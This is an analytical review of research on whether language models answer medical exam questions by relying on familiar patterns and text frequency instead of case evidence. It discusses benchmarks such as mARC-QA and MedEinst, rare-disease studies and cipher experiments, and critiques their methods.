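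In the medical study, 32 of the 100 questions failed the clinician's check, so the clinician presumably removed those where another option was arguable. Sánchez Salido and colleagues used an automatic method and excluded only about 5% of MMLU. The two sets cover different subjects, but the large difference suggests that automatic replacement keeps many such questions.

*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) offers a related explanation for the drops, which is that models may choose the option that seems least wrong. In its tests, every model except GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored below 50% when "None of the above" was correct, even when the prompt included examples in which it was the right answer. This strategy is sensible for ordinary exams, which nearly always include a right answer, but it becomes a problem when a doctor gives a model a short list of diagnoses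 that are all wrong.

*CLEAR* by Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) comes closest to a published reply, and disputes that pattern matching fully explains such failures. They replaced the right answer in three sets of medical questions with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". On the set of difficult real cases published in JAMA journals, GPT-5.2, a model from the end of 2025, chose "None of the Above" about 50% of the time, "I don't know" 25% and "I need assistance" 20%. The patient and the wrong options stayed the same, so the wording of the last option must have caused the difference. Guo and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful has made them reluctant to abstain.

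That explanation is plausible but unproven. A model that has ruled out every option has reached a conclusion that "I don't know" describes badly, so a lower rate needn't indicate reluctance. Guo and colleagues didn't examine how close the remaining options were to the correct one, which matters for the JAMA cases because they ask "What would you do next?" and may have a reasonable second choice. The results show that models from late 2025 still had difficulty when the correct answer was missing, but not that memorized medical knowledge was the cause.

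### Questions written to mislead

Kim and colleagues took a more direct approach. They wrote 100 new questions, called mARC-QA, that make a familiar response attractive but wrong. They built the misleading cues in three ways, sometimes combining them:

- **A cue with a fact that cancels it.** The patient who takes an anticoagulant but has no brain is an example.
- **A tempting action without enough information.** The description brings a common test or treatment to mind but omits a fact needed to justify it, so the right choice is to ask for more information.
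- **A number near a familiar cut-off.** A lab result, for instance, is close to the level at which doctors normally act, but the patient's circumstances mean that the usual level doesn't apply.

The patient without a brain was lethargic and had an abnormal EEG, a recording of electrical activity in the brain. GPT-4o took the EEG as a sign of a possible brain bleed. But anyone without a brain would have an abnormal EEG, so the result wasn't evidence of bleeding. The right answer was to ask for more of the patient's history, because the patient might have been lethargic for years.

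Five physicians averaged 66% on the 100 questions. The four best models, all from 2024 or January 2025, scored lower: 52% for DeepSeek-R1, 50% each for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 48% for o1. With only five physicians, the human average is uncertain by several points, but the gap was statistically significant for every model.

The models were also overconfident by one measure. Kim and colleagues asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and treated agreement among the answers as a measure of confidence. They then calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, which is worst when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. The leading models' answers agreed much more often than they were correct, and smaller models did even worse. Asking a model again is therefore a poor way to catch this kind of mistake.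 But consistency doesn't show whether a wrong answer came from a familiar cue or a false belief, since both would produce the same pattern.

### What the physicians' mistakes reveal

On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the physicians chose the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues checked these questions for flaws, because an ambiguous question or a mistake in the answer key could make both people and models look worse than they are. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of the 20, consistently wrong on eight, and inconsistent on three. Kim and colleagues argue that ambiguous questions would have produced more inconsistent answers. That is reasonable, but mistakes in the key would make both the model and most of the physicians appear wrong, as they did on those eight questions. The researchers inspected the eight and found no systematic flaw.

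DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on the 20 questions that physicians found hardest, almost the same as its 52% on the whole test. On the nine it got right, it seemed to follow the constraints in the description, while most of the physicians did not. This suggests that its errors had different causes from theirs, although 20 questions are too few to be sure.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated mARC-QA as a measure of the Einstellung effect. Their expert reviewers checked that the medical content was suitable, but that doesn't establish why anyone gets a question wrong. Most importantly, the benchmark lacks a version of each question without the misleading cue. If a model answered that version correctly and the misleading one incorrectly, the cue would be a likely cause of the error. Without this comparison, some failures could reflect a general reluctance to ask for more information,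 which 53 of the questions offered as an option. Paired cases, in which one changed finding reverses the diagnosis, provide the missing comparison.

Later models have done much better. Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?*, included mARC-QA in an evaluation of 77 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78% and o3 scored 68%, both above the physicians' average. A newer version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 56%, Claude Sonnet 4 53%, and GPT-4o 34%. Merenda and colleagues removed the letters from the options and required the full text of the answer, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with the original ones. The questions are also public, so some later models may have trained on them.

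Still, a rise from about 50% to 78% within one generation is evidence against the idea that language models are inherently unable to override a familiar cue. The gains varied between models, so one model's result is a poor guide to another's. There appear to be no scores for models released in 2026.

### Irrelevant details and new wording

Other alterations do not change the correct answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, removed the answer options from 512 diagnostic cases in MedQA, so that nine models had to name the diagnosis themselves. In separate versions, they rewrote the cases in a less formal style, replaced medical terms with common abbreviations, or inserted ten medically irrelevant sentences. Clinicians who reviewed samples of the rewritten cases and the inserted sentences agreed that neither should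 affect the diagnosis.

Several models, including DeepSeek-R1, performed well despite the new style and the abbreviations. A model that relied on memorized wording should have done worse. But a rewritten case keeps the same combination of symptoms, so this test can't rule out that the models relied on a more general association between those symptoms and a diagnosis.

Irrelevant sentences did more damage, with losses of up to 9.4 points. Cai and colleagues investigated the cause with two of the weaker models:

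| Version of the case | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 8x7b |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.9% | 40.5% |
| One irrelevant sentence | 35.4% | 38.8% |
| Five irrelevant sentences | 29.2% | 35.7% |
| Ten, scattered through the case | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Ten, in one block | 32.9% | 36.9% |
| Blank space instead of the ten sentences | 39.0% | 39.9% |

Adding blank space had almost no effect, so the meaning of the added sentences must have mattered, not just their length. The models had trouble separating relevant facts from irrelevant ones, especially when the two were mixed. DeepSeek-R1 and another large model, gpt-oss-120b, were affected relatively little. This difficulty matters in practice because Cai and colleagues cite research finding that less than 20% of the words in a medical conversation are medically significant.

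In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) put a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of 150 MedQA questions and compared the answers with those to the same questions without it. Across six models, 20.3% of the answers changed. Some of these changes may have been reasonable, because the phrase sometimes contradicted the case. For example, one question about a newborn could begin by introducing a 45-year-old.

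As with the reworded dilemmas, the right answer stays the same in all these tests, so a model that always gave the usual diagnosis would pass them.

### Taking the options away

A doctor seeing a patient has no list of four possibilities to choose from, so Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from 2,576 questions in three medical collections. The average score of 12 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least about 24 points, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, both from mid-2026. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score measures the ability to use the options, either by eliminating some or by recognizing the right one.

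*The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* (Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller losses. The study gave both models 162 cases from a harder version of MMLU, with and without answer options. Without the options, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.4% to 80.9%, a loss of nine questions, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 90.7% to 88.9%, a loss of three.

The type of question probably explains much of the difference. Bajwa and colleagues asked for a diagnosis, which a model can give without seeing a list, and clinicians graded the replies. Nananukul and Kejriwal's larger study included questions that make little sense without their options. One asks for "the true statement" about a baby tooth, and a model could give a true statement that doesn't match the answer key. Nananukul and Kejriwal say that only the printed choices changed between the two formats, but removing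 the choices from a question like this also changes what it asks. The 31-point drop they report therefore exaggerates how much medical ability depends on seeing the options.

The smaller study is also limited, because its two models may have been able to look things up. Both ran on Perplexity, an AI search service, and cited sources in their answers. The true drop in performance from removing the options is likely to lie between the two results and will depend on what is being asked.

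Removing the answer options prevents a model from recognizing the right answer among them, but the model can still follow a familiar pattern. For example, a typical description of a heart attack leads to the usual diagnosis whether or not the question lists options.

### Have the models seen the questions before?

MedQA has been public since 2021, so its questions have had plenty of time to enter training data. Such contamination can inflate a model's score without improving its ability to treat new patients. Developers seldom publish their training data, so researchers must look for indirect signs of contamination.

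Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only a question's four answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the reconstruction matched the original. The success rate ranged from 9.3% to 26.8% and was highest for Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna. The models scored 88.4% on the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the others, a gap of 7.4 points. When they answered without seeing the options, the gap grew to 14.5 points.

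Memory may explain part of this, but there are other explanations. Four closely related drug names can reveal the subject of a question, and a simple question may be easier both to reconstruct and to answer. The judge also accepted loose matches, since the successful reconstructions contained on average only 18.5% of the original words. Even if memory caused the entire 7.4-point gap, it would add only about two points to the overall multiple-choice score of a model that recognized a quarter of the questions. This is a rough estimate, because a model can have seen a question and still fail to reconstruct it. But most of the models' correct answers were to questions they couldn't reconstruct, and the models scored well on those too.

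New questions provide a more direct check. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had six leading models from late 2025 write difficult exam questions, then used the same six to remove inaccurate or illogical ones. The final 300 questions contained no exact or near copies of items in the main public collections. The models scored between 85.7% and 91.7%, so they didn't need to have seen a question to answer it. On a sample of 90 questions, physicians scored 85.6%, while at least half of the models were right on 94.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

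These questions may have suited the models, since models wrote and approved them. Even when the wording is new, questions generated this way are likely to resemble the exams that the models learned from, with the usual clues leading to the usual answer.

The questions in mARC-QA were also new, and the first models tested on them did badly. Contamination can't explain this, because a model can't repeat a memorized answer to a question it has never seen. A frequency effect could, because many other texts connect anticoagulants with brain bleeds. Checking a test for leaked questions is therefore worthwhile, but even without leaks, a model can do well by relying on familiar patterns if the familiar answer is always right.

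### Asking the model to change the case

A model that understands why an answer is right should be able to identify what would make it wrong. To test this, Deb Purkayastha and colleagues chose a different option for each question and asked the model to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make that option correct. The model then had to answer the edited question.

In one question, the correct starting dose of heparin, an anticoagulant, for a patient weighing 50 kg was 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, was asked to change the question so that 3,000 units would be correct. It doubled the patient's weight to 100 kg, which works. In another question, about a young man with an inflamed bowel, GPT-4o mini changed the man to a woman. The change was irrelevant to the question, and the model gave the same answer as before.

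Only 25.3% of the 900 attempts succeeded. MedGemma did best, with a success rate of 63.3%, but it had answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly. This gap might mean that the model sometimes gave the right answer without identifying the facts that answer depended on. The test's design might also explain the gap, because some alternative answers would require several changes to the case, and the test counted large edits as failures. Language models also judged whether the changes were plausible, and no clinician checked them.

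## Do models prefer common diagnoses to the evidence in the case?

Favoring common diagnoses is usually right, since someone with a cough is far more likely to have a cold than lung cancer. It is a mistake when a doctor overestimates how common the usual disease is, or sticks with it after a finding clearly indicates a rarer one. A language model could make either mistake.

### How much weight a common disease deserves

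The base rate of a disease is how common it is in the relevant population before anyone considers the patient's findings. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine it with a finding. For two diseases, A and B, the rule in odds form is:

odds of B to A after the finding = odds of B to A before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding in patients with B divided by its probability in patients with A.

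Suppose diagnosis A is 20 times as common as diagnosis B, and a finding is 60 times as likely in patients with B as in patients with A. The odds of B to A start at 1 to 20. Multiplying by 60 makes them 3 to 1, so B has a 75% chance if these are the only candidates.

Now suppose that A appears in published text 200 times as often as B, and that a model treats this ratio as the base rate. The odds of B to A become 60 to 200, which gives A a probability of about 77%. The model has given the finding its full weight but still names the wrong disease, because its base rate is wrong. A model that ignored base rates would put B at about 98%, but in a clinic it would diagnose rare diseases in many people who didn't have them.

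If a model had the correct base rate but did not use the finding, it would also answer A, with about 95% confidence. Because both errors lead to the same answer, experimenters need to check separately whether decisive findings affect models' answers and whether the models' base rates are accurate.

### Changing one finding

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a large set of the paired cases that mARC-QA lacked. The researchers started from DDXPlus, a public collection of simulated patients covering 49 diseases, in which each patient has a list of possible diagnoses with probabilities. They kept patients for whom the probabilities of the correct diagnosis and its closest competitor were less than half a percentage point apart.

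A language model turned each record into a first-person description, which became the standard case. To make the altered case, a model picked out the phrase that most clearly supported the original diagnosis over the competitor. It then chose a similarly important finding typical of the competitor and rewrote only the sentence containing the phrase, so that the competitor became the right answer.

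One pair describes a 22-year-old smoker with sudden, stabbing chest pain, a fast heartbeat and low blood oxygen. In the standard case, he has had a spontaneous pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) before, and the right diagnosis is another one. In the altered case, he has instead had deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in a leg. Such a clot can travel to the lungs and cause a pulmonary embolism, which is now the right diagnosis. Nothing else changes, and both cases mention relatives who have had a collapsed lung. The model in this example diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

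GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the pairs, and a pair stayed in the test only if at least two of them accepted the new diagnosis. Four physicians reviewed a sample of 1,500 pairs against seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the diagnoses were appropriate and whether the edit was minimal. They found 96.1% of the sample acceptable. The finished test has 5,383 pairs.

Chen and colleagues used three measures. N is the number of pairs, and C is the number whose standard case the model diagnoses correctly. Among those C pairs, S is the number in which the model switches to the correct new diagnosis for the altered case, and K is the number in which it keeps the original diagnosis.

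- **Baseline accuracy** = C / N
- **Robust accuracy** = S / N
- **Bias trap rate** = K / C

Robust accuracy and the bias trap rate have different denominators, so their sum isn't useful. Dividing robust accuracy by baseline accuracy gives S / C, the share of correctly diagnosed standard cases for which the model also got the altered case right. Subtracting this share and the bias trap rate from 100% gives the share for which it gave some third answer. The last two columns below come from these calculations.

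| Model | Baseline accuracy | Robust accuracy | Bias trap rate | Switched correctly | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.30% | 15.78% | 51.87% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.58% | 10.97% | 60.90% | 20% | 19% |
| Kimi K2 | 47.82% | 12.46% | 47.12% | 26% | 27% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 45.03% | 7.18% | 66.10% | 16% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.09% | 12.36% | 42.98% | 29% | 28% |
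| Lingshu-7B | 14.93% | 3.20% | 36.74% | 21% | 42% |

When GPT-5 had diagnosed a standard case correctly and the right diagnosis then changed, it kept the old diagnosis about 52% of the time, switched to the right one 29% of the time and chose something else 19% of the time. Every model in the table kept the old diagnosis more often than it switched to the right one. The leading models in the table date from 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

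### Are stronger models blinder?

Chen and colleagues conclude that models with better baseline accuracy have stronger expectations, which make them more likely to miss contrary evidence. The two models with the highest baseline accuracy, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both had trap rates above 50%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's trap rate was nine points lower than GPT-5's, but both models switched to the correct diagnosis 29% of the time, so comparing them doesn't support this claim. When Claude failed, it was more likely than GPT-5 to give a third answer. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, had the lowest trap rate of all the single models because it so often named an unrelated disease. A low trap rate can therefore reflect other kinds of error as well as attention to evidence. Gemini supports the claim better, since it switched correctly only 20% of the time.

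The overall pattern is also weak. GPT-5 had only the sixth-highest trap rate among the 15 single models, and Baichuan-M2-32B, a medium-sized medical model, had the highest. Chen and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between model size and robustness.

Each model's trap rate also comes from a different set of cases, because it counts only the pairs in which that model diagnosed the standard case correctly. GPT-5's rate is based on about 2,920 pairs, Claude's on about 2,270, and the weakest model's on about 350. The extra standard cases that GPT-5 solved may have had harder altered versions. A fair comparison of two models would use only the pairs in which both diagnosed the standard case correctly.

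If the two diagnoses in a near-tie really are almost equally probable, a model can reasonably name either one for the standard case, which may partly explain why even GPT-5 scored only 54%. The trap rate then counts only the pairs where the model already leaned toward the first diagnosis. But a near-tie also makes the new answer easier to defend, because replacing a finding that favors the first disease with one that favors the second should make the second more probable.

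That defense depends on DDXPlus's probabilities being realistic, and the case of the young smoker raises doubts about them. In the standard version, the patient has had a collapsed lung before, as have relatives, so a doctor would probably consider another one much more likely than an embolism. In the altered version, the history of a clot is strong evidence for an embolism, but the patient's youth and family history still point toward a collapsed lung. A careful doctor would want to rule out both.

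The checks did not fully settle this. The judging models were asked whether the description made the new diagnosis "plausible and likely", not whether it was more likely than the old one. The physicians assessed the diagnoses, but Chen and colleagues report no test in which physicians diagnosed the cases without seeing the intended answers, so it is unclear how often doctors, like the models, would have kept the old diagnosis.

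The three judges were also among the models tested. If this had any effect, it probably helped them, since pairs whose answers they rejected were less likely to be kept. It makes comparisons with other models less fair, but it can't easily explain why GPT-5 and Gemini failed so often. In many of these pairs, the same model must have accepted a diagnosis as a judge and then failed to give it when tested.

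*MedEinst* is good evidence that models from 2025 often kept a diagnosis after a finding that should have changed it, but much weaker evidence that they did so because the original disease was more common. If frequency were the cause, models should keep the original diagnosis more often when it is the more common of the two diseases than when it is the rarer one. Chen and colleagues do not report results separately for these two cases. They do describe high trap rates for diseases such as pulmonary embolism and early HIV infection, whose symptoms overlap with those of influenza or anxiety. But a disease that resembles a common one is also hard to diagnose for reasons unrelated to training data.

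### Counting diseases in training text

Training text could give a model the wrong base rates, because writers don't mention diseases in proportion to how many people have them. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure this mismatch in the Pile, a public collection of English text used to train several open models. The researchers counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for different racial, ethnic and gender groups. White people were the racial or ethnic group mentioned most often for 87 of the diseases. Only 15 of the diseases had usable US statistics. For these, Indigenous people often had the highest rate, although the text rarely mentioned them.

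The researchers then measured the probability that models assigned to sentences saying that patients with a given disease usually belonged to a given group. They used Kendall's tau to compare the models' rankings of the groups with rankings from the real statistics and the text counts. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. For models trained only on the Pile, the models' rankings were essentially unrelated to the real statistics. They usually agreed somewhat better with the text counts, but for race and ethnicity, the group a model ranked first often differed from the one the text mentioned most.

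*Cross-Care* ranks groups of people within each disease, so it doesn't show whether a model overestimates how common one disease is compared with another. It does give a reason not to assume that a model's base rates are copied directly from word counts. In the worked example, the ratio of 200 in the text need not carry over to the model.

Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, took a different approach. They built a program that diagnoses by counting, and compared it with language models trained on the same or similar text. GPT-4o first reduced each exam question to five short findings, such as "double vision". The program then looked up how often each candidate diagnosis *d* appeared in the text, written C(*d*), and how often it appeared near each finding *x*, written C(*d*, *x*). With *k* findings, the score of a diagnosis is:

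score(*d*) = Σ log C(*d*, *x*) − (*k* − 1) log C(*d*)

Adding a tiny constant to each count avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The formula is Bayes' rule with text counts in place of medical statistics. It uses the number of times a disease is mentioned as that disease's base rate, and treats the findings as independent once the disease is known.

One question describes a woman with double vision, a drooping eyelid and weakness that gets worse with exercise. The correct diagnosis is myasthenia gravis, a disorder of the connection between nerves and muscles. The text mentions multiple sclerosis far more often, but "muscle weakness" appears near myasthenia gravis 49,856 times and near multiple sclerosis 27,264 times. The program ranked myasthenia gravis first and multiple sclerosis last. A program that relies on counts therefore doesn't always choose the disease mentioned most often.

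On 719 diagnostic questions from MedQA with five options each, the program did about as well as the models:

| Training text | Counting program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 46.7% | 44.1% (OLMo 7B) |
| RedPajama | 44.5% | 47.0% (LLaMA 65B) |

Jia and colleagues infer that simple associations in text can account for a substantial part of such scores. But the program and the models mostly got different questions right. The program and OLMo were both correct on 24.8% of the questions, compared with about 20.6% expected for two unrelated methods with the same accuracies. If OLMo had worked mainly by counting, the overlap should have been much larger. The result shows that a score of around 45% doesn't require reasoning, but it leaves open how OLMo reached its answers. Both models are also old and weak, and recent models score far above 45% on MedQA questions, so this kind of counting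 can't account for their results.

Training text also covers medical language unevenly. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, in *How does my language model understand clinical text?*, found that models understood clinical jargon better when it appeared more often in training text. Much of the jargon that doctors regularly use in their notes was rare in that text. A condition could therefore be common in a hospital but unfamiliar to a model in the words doctors use for it.

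### Rare diseases against less rare ones

Rare diseases are often defined as those that affect fewer than 1 in 2,000 people. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) describes early results on diagnosing them with language models as mixed and often contradictory. Part of the problem is that many tests contain only rare diseases. For example, Gupta, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Rare Disease Diagnosis*, tested four models on 176 cases from the television series *House M.D.* and found accuracies from 16.48% to 38.64%. Without results for common diseases presented in the same way, such scores can't show that rarity caused the errors.

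*One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, August 2026) directly compared how well models diagnose ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than 1 in 100,000 people, and less rare ones. The researchers sampled 2,000 published patient records, each reduced to a list of standardized findings such as "seizures" or "short stature". For each record, models had to list five possible diagnoses in order. The table gives the share of cases in which the right diagnosis came first.

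| System | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 37.4% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Profile-matching program | 31.4% | 25.6% |

The last row shows the results of a simple program that compares the patient's findings with a database of disease profiles. All eight small general models in the study scored 4.6% or less on ultra-rare diseases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model from 2026, scored several times higher but still lost more than half its accuracy.

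A few famous diseases inflate the table's accuracy gap between less rare and ultra-rare diseases. Neurofibromatosis type 1 alone made up about a third of the less rare cases in the full collection. When Jiang and colleagues gave every disease equal weight, the small models' accuracy on less rare diseases fell from around 40% to around 10%. The models were still two to six times as accurate on these diseases as on ultra-rare ones, down from roughly nine to 25 times.

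Some of it may even come from using correct base rates. Suppose one disease affects 50 times as many people as another, and the findings are 10 times as likely under the rarer disease. In the general population, the more common disease is still five times as probable, so a model should list it first. In a collection where both diseases appear equally often, that choice would be wrong ten times out of eleven. Nearly half of the records in the full collection involved ultra-rare diseases, a far higher share than in the general population. This is closer to the mix at a specialist genetics clinic, where different base rates would apply. It also suits the profile-matching program, which doesn't account for how common a disease is.

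*MoBayes* (2026) presents a system that uses a language model for conversation and a separate Bayesian program for diagnosis. The study divided the 49 diseases in DDXPlus into common, medium and rare groups. GPT-5.4 alone did much worse on the rare group, while the combined system did about equally well on all three. GPT-5.4 also declined to give a diagnosis more often in rare cases, yet was less accurate when it did give one. *MoBayes* attributes GPT-5.4's weaker results on rare diseases to common diseases appearing more often in training text, but this is an inference, since OpenAI has not published the model's training data.

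Diseases that are rare in the population are usually rare in text too, so it is hard to tell which kind of rarity matters. Jiang and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing diseases with similar numbers of cases in their collection, using those numbers as a stand-in for how much doctors had written about each disease. The gap between less rare and ultra-rare diseases barely changed. But the number of cases only roughly reflects how much text about a disease was in a model's training data, and a stricter matching left only 13 pairs of diseases. They also cite RareArena, a benchmark based on published case reports, which found the opposite. Models tested on it did no worse as diseases became rarer in the population, and its researchers linked accuracy to the number of mentions in PubMed, a database of medical literature. RareArena's result is what we would expect if frequency in text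 matters, but neither study has separated the two kinds of rarity.

### Not knowing a disease and passing it over

Low accuracy on rare diseases could come from missing knowledge or from passing over a disease that the model knows.

Jiang and colleagues argue that the models failed to use the evidence, because the profile-matching program found the right disease more often from the same findings. This shows that the findings contained useful information. But the program had a database of 8,553 disease profiles, while the models had to rely on memory. A model that didn't know a disease's profile would have failed for lack of knowledge, even when given all the evidence.

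The program's accuracy is also uncertain. One person created 98.7% of the patient records and wrote many of the disease profiles, so the records may match the profiles better than they would in a clinic. The 25.6% in the table already excludes some of this overlap, and a stricter correction lowers it to 5.2%. On three independently compiled collections, the program averaged 23.0%, but its results ranged from 0% to 53.8%. It probably outperforms small models on ultra-rare diseases, but its small lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro is not reliable.

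A model that lists the right disease second or third must have learned something about it. But four of the eight small models included the right disease among their five suggestions in fewer than 5% of ultra-rare cases. This suggests that missing knowledge was a large part of their problem, although a model could also have learned about the right disease and still filled its five suggestions with more common ones.

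Asking about a disease directly is a better check of whether a model knows it. *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.7, on the main features of rare diseases and the genes involved, without asking for a diagnosis. A full test would then give each model cases of the diseases it had described correctly. Errors on those cases would be much more likely to come from passing over a disease the model knows.

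*MedEinst* has part of this problem too. Diagnosing the standard case correctly shows that the model can recognize the old disease, but the altered case requires it to recognize the new one. It may keep the old diagnosis because it knows little about the new disease. Ignorance is less likely here than with ultra-rare diseases, since all 49 conditions are fairly well known. The trap rate would still be easier to interpret if it counted only pairs in which the model had also correctly diagnosed a standard case of the new disease.

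Other studies from 2026 confirm that rare diseases are difficult for models, but do not identify the cause. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) found that models were very poor at diagnosing rare diseases from real clinical notes. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (2026) found that traditional rare-disease software was more accurate than models on 5,213 published case reports.

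Giving a model access to outside information can change the result. DeepRare, a system that combines language models with medical search tools, put the right diagnosis first in 64.4% of 163 difficult cases, according to LabMedica's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in Rare Disease Detection*. Five experienced physicians with the same patient data reached 54.6%. This result is consistent with a lack of knowledge causing many of the earlier failures, but a search can also bring up a disease that the model had learned about in training and passed over.

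## Why does repetition in training data pull answers towards the familiar?

Common diseases appear often in both hospitals and text, so diagnostic cases make it hard to isolate the effect of text. Ciphers avoid this problem because no fact about the world makes one decoded message more likely to be correct than another. McCoy and colleagues based their account of frequency effects on tasks like this. They released it in 2023 and published it in a journal in 2024, so their results describe models from that period.

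### Why a likely answer can beat the right one

A model that predicts text has to find the most probable output for a given input. Bayes' rule splits that probability into two factors:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the input. The second is how probable the answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the input. Only one sentence fits an encoded message, so the first factor should be zero for every other sentence and the second shouldn't matter. But a neural network rarely estimates these probabilities exactly. It gives some wrong sentences a small chance of fitting, so a wrong sentence that is much more probable as text than the right one can get a higher overall score.

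In the main test, GPT-4 had to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted thirteen places. It correctly decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a likely English sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Someone who shifts the letters back one at a time would find both kinds equally easy.

When a model can extract almost no information from the input, only the second factor is left to determine its answer. GPT-4 was given a sentence about a university professor, encoded by shifting each letter ten places, and decoded it as Hamlet's "To be or not to be."

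The account also predicts trouble with rare tasks, because a network that has seen few examples of a task will judge the fit less accurately. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, but fewer than 3% of those with any other shift. These three shifts are the most common ones online. A shift of one is the simplest, Julius Caesar used three, and web forums use thirteen to hide spoilers. The method is the same for all of them. McCoy and colleagues compared common and rare versions of several other tasks:

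| Task | Common version | Rare version | Models significantly better at the common version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Shift of 13 | Shift of 12 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 |
| Apply a formula | (9/5)x + 32 | (7/5)x + 31 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 |
| Form an acronym | First letters | Second letters | All five tested |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | Reverse order | All five tested |

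The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. McCoy and colleagues estimated from a public collection of web text that sorting in alphabetical order is 150 times as common as sorting in reverse alphabetical order.

Claude 3 is a partial exception, because it also did well on some rare shifts. It had apparently learned a more general way of decoding, but it was still most accurate on a shift of thirteen.

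### Applying the account to an altered dilemma

Suppose the usual version of a dilemma appears in text 1,000 times as often as an altered version in which, say, the parents have consented. Suppose also that the sentence stating their consent is 100 times as likely to appear in the altered version as in the usual one. By Bayes' rule, the usual version is still 10 times as likely. A program that samples from these probabilities would give the familiar answer about ten times in eleven, and one that always picks the most probable answer would give it every time.

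This is a model of the error, and all its numbers are invented. A sentence saying that the parents have consented rules out a refusal, so for a careful reader the ratio should be infinite. The ratio of 100 represents a network that uses the sentence but gives it too little weight. The error therefore requires both lopsided training data and an imperfect reading of the case.

The model makes predictions that an experimenter could check:

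| Case | Frequency favors the usual version by | Cues favor the altered version by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous dilemma, one cue | 1,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 | Usual version wins, 10 to 1 |
| Famous dilemma, two independent cues | 1,000 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 | Altered version wins, 10 to 1 |
| Less famous dilemma, one cue | 50 to 1 | 100 to 1 | Altered version wins, 2 to 1 |

Stronger or repeated cues that a case differs from the familiar one should help a model answer correctly, though restating the same fact would help less than adding a second independent fact. Models should also make this mistake less often with less famous cases.

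Some evidence now supports the prediction about fame. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is simply three days after Friday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 human participants did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% correctly, compared with 50.5% of the originals.

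The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to write the rest word for word. When a model had memorized a riddle better, it was more likely to solve the original (odds ratio 1.43) and less likely to solve the altered version (0.76). A generally stronger model should do better on both, so differences in ability can't easily explain this. But this is a correlation across 30 riddles, and the most widely copied ones may differ in other ways, such as having a more striking trick. The models also answered without extended reasoning, so the results may not hold when the same models reason at length.

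Familiar wording also seems to matter. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports a test of altered classic puzzles in both their original settings and new ones. Every model did better when the setting was new, although the underlying problem was the same. In the original setting, even reasoning models gave the solution to the unaltered puzzle about a fifth of the time. Testing the prediction about stronger or repeated cues still requires an experiment that varies only the cues.

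### How models memorize repeated text

Each time a passage appears in training, the model becomes slightly more likely to produce it, but training on other passages can undo part of that increase. Repeating the passage restores what was lost. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tracked this process in Pythia, a family of open models, in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They found that this forgetting explains why a model needs many copies of a text before it can recite it. They could also remove memorized text from the finished model by changing a small set of influential parameters.

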